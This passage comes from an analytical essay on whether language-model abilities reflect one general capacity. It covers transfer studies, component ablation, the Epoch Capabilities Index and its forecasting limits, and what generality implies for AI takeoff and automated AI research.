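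The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, programming and science heavily, so reinforcement learning on any subject could bring out what the model already knew, while less familiar subjects required new learning. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure how much of each subject was in the pretraining data. If it is right, it weakens the transfer claim, because transfer would help less on unfamiliar tasks, where it is most useful. The study also found that training on other subjects improved scores less on harder benchmarks, even within mathematics and programming.

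Smaller studies also found uneven transfer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra performance by 29.1 percent and geometry performance by 22.3 percent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), puzzle training helped mathematics but not programming. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that training on each of the other tasks improved results on a multilingual knowledge test, but training on that test barely improved the others. Such one-way transfer is compatible with a single capacity, because a task can depend heavily on the capacity and still be a poor way to train it.

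The most distant transfer comes from data with no language at all. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models that learned language faster after first learning to predict patterns on a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. However, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that models gradually lose what they learned from such artificial data once language training begins, and that repeating ordinary text works better.

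### When one subject costs another

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, about the level of guessing. When they trained on mathematics first, the science score reached 40.8 percent. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that replacing a mixed set of mathematics problems with harder ones raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on the programming test HumanEval by 9.2 points.

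Most of these losses seem to come from training on one subject after another, so they don't show that the subjects compete for a fixed amount of ability. When Yang and colleagues mixed mathematics, science and logic in one training run, the model scored higher in science and logic than models trained on those subjects alone, and only 2.3 points lower in mathematics.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a very different one, such as translation after training on sentiment. The loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of the model's components, and freezing those components during training prevented part of it. Two tasks can therefore share components without improving together, because training may adapt a shared component to one task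 at the other's expense.

### What happens when parts of a model fail

Researchers can also disable parts of a model and see which abilities get worse, much as psychologists study brain injuries. If one mechanism produced all performance, damaging it should weaken every ability.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models on 46 tasks involving language or formal, physical or social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activity between the two questions by its influence on the answer. When they disrupted the most important 0.1 percent of neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5 percent on tasks of a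 different kind.

This is strong evidence that models have specialised parts, but it is only weak evidence against general ones. The method assigns zero importance to a neuron that behaves the same way for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, however much the model's answers depend on it. A general mechanism, such as one that keeps track of the question, might behave almost identically in both cases, so the method could easily miss it.

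Other studies find both specialised and shared parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling two attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use, cut one Llama model's score on school arithmetic by 35 percent. Disabling the heads most important for mathematics left its general language ability intact. But *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that three smaller models had no neurons devoted mainly to one academic subject, although about 1 percent were devoted mainly to one language or to code. Models may divide their work by type of processing rather than by academic subject.

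*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that a small Llama model used for all six tasks tested. One attended mostly to the start of the text, one to the important words or numbers in the question, and one partly to the answer labels. These heads are general, but they seem to help the model read the question more than solve it.

A broader disturbance also affects abilities unevenly. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, altered a large share of the parameters in five models at once. Each layer they changed amplifies some patterns in its input more than others. They replaced every amplification strength σ with

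m × (σ/m)^(1 + α),

where m is the geometric mean of the strengths in that layer. A positive α makes strong amplification stronger and weak amplification weaker, and a negative α evens them out. If m is 1 and α is 0.2, a strength of 4 becomes 5.3 and a strength of 0.25 becomes 0.19.

Across 118 subtasks, large positive values of α harmed language and deduction most consistently, while moderate negative values sometimes improved factual or narrow tasks. When models had to answer without showing their reasoning, one Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 32.4 to 55.1 percent, but no model gained more than half a point on a school science test. These figures overstate the method's benefit because they come from the best of nine settings for each test. Still, a disturbance that only raised or lowered a single capacity should not have improved some abilities while harming others.

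This evidence counts against a single mechanism explaining performance on every task. It better fits process overlap theory, in which tasks draw on different combinations of general and specialised processes. But it can't rule out a general property, such as a model's size or the quality of its training, that improves many separate parts of the model.

### What developers build and buy

In 2026, general-purpose language models produced major new results in mathematics, where one might have expected a program built only for mathematics to do better. This is some evidence for the strong version, though limited, because developers train these models heavily on mathematics. The results would be stronger evidence of transfer if the models had not had that training, or if the training that produced the results had also improved unrelated abilities.

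Developers, however, pay for specialised training environments in fields such as accounting and law, which they would have little reason to do if training on mathematics and programming improved everything. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than the "Claudiness" component in benchmark scores.

Developers have good reasons to pay for specialised training even if transfer is strong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on the most helpful other subject improved logic by 13 points, while training on logic improved it by 77, so a developer who needed logic would buy logic problems. Specialised environments can also teach facts that a model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as how a particular company's software works. And a developer might buy an environment for one industry because it expects the training to help with others.

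The amount of specialised training each new field requires would be more informative than total spending. If a general capacity for learning is rising, newer models should need fewer examples than older ones to reach the same level in a field new to both. Total spending can't show this, because developers may spend more simply to enter more fields or aim for higher scores.

### A benchmark nobody trained for

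The unusual benchmark that Epoch AI proposes would avoid the problem of developers paying for each improvement. If nobody has worked on an ability, models with higher general scores should be better at it in the deep world but not in the contingent world.

Such a benchmark is hard to build. Outsiders can't check what leading models trained on, so researchers could use fully open models such as OLMo3 and search their training data. But copies of a question are easier to find than related practice examples. A puzzle with new rules might still resemble thousands of puzzles in the data.

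A task is also useless if every model fails it, and choosing one because the best models do badly on it would make the correlation look weaker than it is for unusual tasks in general. Researchers also need enough models, since with 20, a correlation below about 0.44 would not be clearly different from zero. Once the benchmark becomes well known, developers can start training for it.

Even a strong correlation could arise just because better models are better at reading the instructions and giving answers in the right format. These skills accounted for much of the apparent transfer in the experiments on mathematics. Researchers could check this with an easy version of the benchmark that has the same instructions and answer format. If the best models were ahead only on the hard version, reading and formatting would be an unlikely explanation.

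## Forecasting with a single capability index

Forecasters can use the weak version without knowing whether the strong version is true. If one number per model predicts most benchmark scores, extending the trend in that number forecasts many scores at once, regardless of why the scores correlate. An index also stays useful longer than a single benchmark, because the best models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks within months or a few years, which leaves too short a record to extrapolate.

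### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0 to near 100 percent over a narrow range of capability.

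The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and three models have these scores:

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 27% | Not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 73% |

By the formula, scores of 27, 73 and 88 percent correspond to C − D values of −1, +1 and +2. If X has a capability of 0, the easier benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and Y has a capability of 3. The harder benchmark then has a difficulty of 4, and Z has a capability of 5. The formula predicts that Z would score 98 percent on the easier benchmark and X 2 percent on the harder one.

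Real scores never fit this neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Their original values were 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 points. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

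### What the index predicts and where it misses

The formula allows models to differ along only one dimension, so a good fit would not prove that they actually do. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model and that they chose it for simplicity. To test whether one dimension is enough, this formula has to be compared with one that gives each model several capabilities. In Zhu's comparison, several factors predicted slightly better than one.

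The single number still predicts well. When Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time, the index accounted for 86 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. That figure somewhat overstates how well the index predicts, because part of the variance comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. Within single benchmarks, the index accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variance for those with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent for those with more than 40.

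It also predicts a measure that played no part in the calculation. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

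This gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, and the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the index's public scale. The index accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. FrontierMath reached 97 percent, but with only about ten models. Ho and colleagues did not adjust for release date, and both the index and the time horizon rise over time, so the correlation is probably weaker among models released around the same time.

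The largest prediction errors fit the pattern of Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for some subjects. A mathematics index of 170 means that a model does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with 170 points overall. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. At the recent rate of progress, the six points between Astra's two subject scores amount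 to about five months. An overall forecast can easily be wrong by that much for a particular subject.

Tuning models to well-known benchmarks seems to distort the index only slightly. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported results for with benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first kind, or about three points, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. The test would miss tuning that also raised scores on the unreported benchmarks.

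### Observational scaling laws

Researchers had forecast with a few numbers per model before this index existed. Establishing an ordinary scaling law usually means training a series of models. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided that cost with observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models. Their method had three steps:

1. Principal component analysis reduces each model's benchmark scores to a few components.
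2. Within a family of similar models, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
3. A fitted curve relates the components to performance on a new task.

A forecaster can then go from a planned amount of compute to the components, and from those to a score on the new task.

Kearns later argued that the main component was largely a proxy for model size and also absorbed random error, which should make predictions for new tasks worse. But Kearns's own model was not significantly better at predicting hidden tasks. The criticism therefore gives more reason to avoid calling the component a capability than to avoid forecasting with it. A component that tracks size can forecast well as long as developers improve their models mainly by making them larger. It becomes unreliable when progress comes from other sources, as it did when developers began training models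 to reason at length.

Ho and colleagues left compute out of their index, so they could check afterwards how the two were related. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute added 0.39 units, or about nine public points. The term b, which stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, rose by about 0.3 units a year among the leading models, so each year developers needed about one-sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

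This lets a forecaster estimate what would happen if developers stopped increasing compute. The central estimate is that the index would still rise by about seven points a year. But estimates of k varied widely across the three families, and the plausible range is about two to twelve points a year.

### The trend and the latest scores

Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models that did not reason at length before answering. The predicted record for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

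Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, compared with the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the new score as above the earlier trend. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

A score of 174 is about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it, and just inside the interval. Some of that lead may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI refits every model's score whenever new results arrive, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. If the revisions raised Fable 5.2's score by as much, its lead over the September line would be about three points without them.

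The statistical method also changed in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the new version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness that is likely to matter most for the strongest models. The logistic curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Replacing the perfect score with 99 percent puts the model 4.6 units above a benchmark with a slope of 1, while replacing it with 99.9 percent puts the model 6.9 units above.

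Straight-line forecasts have so far been too low. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived soon after. Their trend of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year on the public scale. Extending it from GPT-5 in August 2025 would have given a score of 166 or 167 for November 2026.

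Forecasts of time horizons are much less certain than forecasts of the index, because the formula magnifies small differences in the index. Ho and colleagues' trend reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028, which the formula converts to 1,900 hours. Two months later, the trend reaches 4.5 units, which converts to 2,800 hours. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

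### Looking for acceleration

If AI systems were making AI research much faster, the index should start to rise more steeply. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method would detect such a change. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but when the rate had not changed, it still raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate. In the real data, they found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024.

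Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted all three best. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models taking it get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on these conditions in training.

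If a single capacity had started to grow faster, WeirdML scores should have sped up too. The difference is some evidence for separate skills, but it is weak because only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a break in the trend and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. With Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, that ratio would be 2.3. Anthropic's scores are not directly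 comparable with the public ones because few models have both.

An index is attractive here because the alternative is often to ask people. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

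In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's index when assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Globaia's summary, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published one, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The figure therefore depends on which models an outsider can see. METR's overall estimate was still subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

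Google DeepMind also has an internal index. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported that the index had risen at a steady rate and that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater computing power and organisational investment. A steeper slope can't show by itself whether AI did the research, because a larger training run or a better method invented by people would also make the index rise faster.

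### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Judging acceleration also requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Epoch AI says its index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing in the data establishes this. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50 percent better.

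The spacing comes from Epoch AI's choice of curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50 to 73 percent is the same gain in capability as going from 73 to 88 percent. On a straight line, the first gain is about 1.5 times the second. Ho and colleagues tried straight lines that stop at 0 and 100 percent, and these fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve did, explaining 87 percent of the variance compared with 86 percent.

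People's impressions don't clearly support the spacing either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 only 0.6, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, and that the data on GPT-3 are sparse. Lewis attributes the size of the gaps to the statistical model's assumptions.

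The size of an advance also depends on the measure used. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than Opus 4.5 on the index, an ordinary gain for a few months, but its time horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The table shows how much the choice of scale can matter, using an invented index that rises by ten points a year:

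| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Scale that doubles every 5 points | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Square root of (index − 120) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, explosive on the second and slowing on the third. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and with suitable curves they could predict the same benchmark scores. Whether progress looks exponential, or seems to be gradually speeding up or slowing down, therefore depends as much on the choice of scale as on AI itself.

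A sudden break is harder to explain this way, because smoothly relabelling the scale can bend a whole line but can't put a sharp corner in it. If the rate doubles overnight on one scale, it doubles overnight on the other. Lewis instead attributes the 2024 break to the tests changing at about the same time as the models. Benchmark designers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new reasoning models' strengths. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The formula is supposed to allow for different slopes, but it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and that all benchmarks measure the same ability.

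METR's time horizon may have a similar fault. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the others are longer and have many steps. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, which is about where METR's trend bends. The two measures may therefore agree because they share a distortion.

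Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The new benchmarks could be better at telling models apart, and the formula could have correctly accounted for that. Refitting the index for each model with only the benchmarks that existed before its release would be a useful check, but it would leave even fewer scores. For now, the speed-up from 6 to 14 points a year is good evidence that something changed in 2024 but poor evidence that capability began to grow twice as fast. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's ratio of slopes, especially if the company adds new internal benchmarks as its models improve.

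The objection barely affects rankings, because stretching a scale does not change the order of the models on it. Lewis found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The order of closely ranked models can still depend on which benchmarks go into the index, as it did for Astra and Fable 5.1.

If one developer's lag behind another is measured in months instead of points, it is also the same on any scale that ranks models in the same order. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 points when it came out in July 2026. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March, so the lag was about four months.

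Forecasts of when models will pass a given benchmark don't depend on the choice of scale either, for a similar reason. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.2 per point. To score 75 percent, a model would need 180 + ln(3)/0.2, or 185.5 points. If the record rises 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's 174, a model would get there in about ten months, in September 2027. If Fable 5.2 was a lucky outlier and the record returns to Epoch AI's line, the date is February 2028. Someone using a different scale would draw a curve instead of a straight line but get the same dates.

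Such a forecast still assumes the trend continues, which no choice of scale can guarantee. The estimated difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is also uncertain, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them and such scores contain little information about where the curve will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, in which case models will pass them earlier than the index predicts.

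## What the strong version implies for timelines and takeoff

The strong version matters most for forecasts about what capability indexes don't cover, such as jobs that no benchmark resembles, fields developers have not invested in, and what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves.

### Where the forecasts differ

In 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. If a single capacity made that possible, forecasters should also expect success soon in law, engineering and management, even without much training in those fields. If the strong version is false, the result is little evidence that AI will soon succeed in law. It may still be evidence of coming progress in programming, because computers can check answers in both mathematics and programming during reinforcement learning, but that reason doesn't extend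 to law.

The strong version also implies that AI will automate different tasks at close to the same time. Suppose AI's general capacity rises by 14 points a year and the tasks in an office need between 170 and 198 points. AI would then automate the last task within two years of the first. If each task instead needs its own training, the order depends on where developers find money and data, and decades could separate the first task from the last.

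If many fields were automated at around the same time, that would not prove the strong version, since rich developers can pay for progress in many fields at once. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this strategy and thinks developers have the resources to continue it. But it concludes that if we are closer to the contingent world, where each ability takes separate work, every gain on every benchmark "must be paid for". Capabilities would then keep improving broadly only as long as growth and investment continued.

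A fall in investment would slow progress whether or not the strong version is true, because raising a general capacity also costs money. If it is true, all fields should slow down together. Otherwise, developers would have to choose which fields to keep funding, and the rest would stall.

### A field with data and a field without

The difference is largest for fields in which training data are scarce. Take programming, where data are plentiful, and running building projects, where most of what goes wrong is never written down. Suppose that AI stands at 40 points in both and needs 100 to match an expert. Training on programming adds 12 points a year to programming, and the few records from building sites add 2 points a year to project management. Each point gained in programming also adds t points to project management, so

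yearly gain in project management = 2 + 12t.

AI reaches expert level in programming after five years. The table shows how long it takes to reach that level in project management, assuming programming keeps improving at the same rate throughout. In the last column, extra investment has doubled the rate of progress in programming to 24 points a year.

| Transfer t | Yearly gain | Years to expert level | Years if programming improves twice as fast |
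|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 19 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

With no transfer, project management arrives 25 years after programming, and spending more on programming doesn't bring that date forward. With strong transfer, it arrives a few months after programming. Even a transfer of 0.1 brings the date forward by 11 years, so forecasters need to know how much transfer there is, not just whether there is any.

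Experiments roughly indicate t for neighbouring subjects. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, each point it gained in mathematics came with gains of 0.35 points in logic and 0.15 in puzzles. Some of those gains probably came from practice with the answer format, and t is probably lower between programming and construction work, which are further apart than mathematics and puzzles.

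The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised the same question in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* when she asked what would happen if training on games, code and other simulated domains began to transfer well to domains where data are hard to collect. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued there that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. In the example, this limit is the 2 points a year that come from building sites. The limit matters a great deal when t is near 0 and hardly at all when t is 0.8.

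### Why compact intelligence would mean a faster takeoff

Takeoff is the speed-up in progress that may follow when AI systems start to improve AI. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* argues that takeoff would be much faster if general intelligence is compact, with efficient general algorithms, than if it is an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers:

1. The speed of takeoff depends on how much each further investment in intelligence adds to what a system can do, and on how much money that ability earns.
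2. Within a single domain, these returns shrink. The essay's example is an agent that earns money from its predictions by betting or selling insurance, where it finds that the returns to greater accuracy fall exponentially.
3. If intelligence is compact, an improvement in one domain carries over to others, including new ones, so developers earn a return on it many times.
4. If intelligence is an ensemble, an improvement mostly stays in its own domain, and a system has to learn every other domain separately.
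5. Investors would therefore put more money into a compact intelligence than into an ensemble, which would widen the gap in speed.

The essay concludes that takeoff would probably be very slow if intelligence is an ensemble. Strongly superhuman AI might then never appear, because developers could earn more by investing in something else.

The second premise is the weakest. The author accepts that the exponential fall applies only to some uses of predictions. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, being slightly more accurate than one's rivals can bring rising returns. Prediction is also only one part of intelligence, and the author has no formal account of returns to the other parts.

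The argument also needs a premise about feedback. For progress to speed up, each improvement must make the next one easier to find, and a compact intelligence doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the first improvement in a domain is worth 1 unit and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. However many improvements there are, their total value stays below 2. If every improvement worked equally well in 100 domains, the total would stay below 200. Transfer makes the total a hundred times larger, but the returns still shrink at the same rate.

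The essay's evidence from humans mostly points towards an ensemble. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A fully general algorithm for faces should not narrow in this way. But in people born blind, the visual cortex can take on reading braille, which suggests that some of the brain's learning machinery is general.

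### Whether research skills are enough

A common reply is that an intelligence explosion, a takeoff in which each AI quickly builds a better one, requires only the skills that go into AI research, such as programming, choosing data, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A system could learn each of these separately, without a single general capacity, and be useless at everything else.

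The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, allows for this possibility by distinguishing a "superhuman AI researcher", which may only be able to take over AI research, from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who explains the distinction in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the first to lead quickly to the second, because people could use the first to build better AI.

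The strong version isn't necessary for an explosion, as the reply rightly says, but generality still affects how soon an AI would have the full set of research skills. If AI did 80 percent of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go at most five times as fast, or 20 times if AI did 95 percent. If the strong version is true, AI should master the last research skills soon after the others, which would remove this limit. Otherwise, a single skill that AI is slow to learn could hold research back for years.

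Some evidence suggests that AI models' research skills are uneven. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best closed models did well on programming and data analysis but fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. None reliably met the organisation's standards. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are a small sample, but the weaknesses were in skills that AI research needs.

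Generality also affects how far an explosion would spread beyond AI research. Automated researchers could invent a better learning method, which would help in every field where a system can get data. They could also build training material for one field after another, far more cheaply than people do now. An explosion could therefore reach many fields even in the contingent world, although training for each field would still cost something. But automated researchers could not write down what happened on building sites where nobody kept records. Someone would have to collect such data, or the learning method would have to need far less of it.

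A different objection to takeoff applies whether or not abilities are general. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to another that is r times as large, and the loop sustains itself only if r is at least 1. If r is lower, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − r) times the original one. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11 to 25 percent to the original improvement before dying out. Naam still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

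### Patel's forecast

Until recently, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

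His argument starts from signs that AI already speeds up AI research. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used the company's coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures measure use and responsibility more than results, but he also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

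Patel then treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that measurably improve their models and don't care much about theory. Persistence and the ability to connect known ideas should therefore achieve a lot there. He gives the example of the transformer. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its central idea.

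This step requires only limited generality. Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics because a computer can check results in both fields and both reward the same kind of search. The prediction might still come true if a developer trained for each separately.

The step from AI research to "every field" depends much more on generality. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. It is still better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to be generally capable in the way people are.

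His reason is that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many other domains. This is the transfer claim applied to learning methods, as with AlphaZero. It doesn't commit Patel to the strong version for trained models, and his remarks about GPT-6 suggest that he doesn't think one capacity accounts for everything a model can do.

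A general method still needs data from each field, but Patel argues that AI researchers without expertise in other subjects can do much of the work on data. In a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, he and his collaborators found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. This is good evidence that automated researchers could improve pretraining, but weaker evidence for fields like project management, because filtering can only select from what someone has already recorded.

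He also proposes measures of general progress, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Success on these tests would be better evidence for the last step of his forecast than more results in mathematics, because they measure learning in unfamiliar domains.

### Erdil's doubts

On 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated how likely such a rapid takeoff is, in a conversation Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

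The main disagreement is about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, computing power is fixed, and so is data, apart from what AI generates. Better AI systems use these resources more efficiently, which produces still better systems, and the loop continues until, for example, ten years of progress have happened in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that the loop would run that far.

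This doubt applies even if the strong version is true, because researchers might not be able to raise the one capacity that governs all tasks much without more computing power. Generality affects whether progress can continue with fixed data, as the argument assumes. If skills transfer widely, a model can get much further with the same data, and the loop is more likely to continue. If they don't, automated researchers will soon need data from fields they can't simulate.

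Kokotajlo's argument relies on generality at a later step. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly, and AI systems to learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Like Patel, he predicts that researchers will find a more general way of learning. This prediction doesn't require current models to have a single capacity already.

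Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, sooner than the three decades in the title of an earlier interview with Patel. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. If one model could beat any new game, that would be strong evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks if it hadn't trained on similar games, but much weaker evidence if developers had first trained it on thousands of games.

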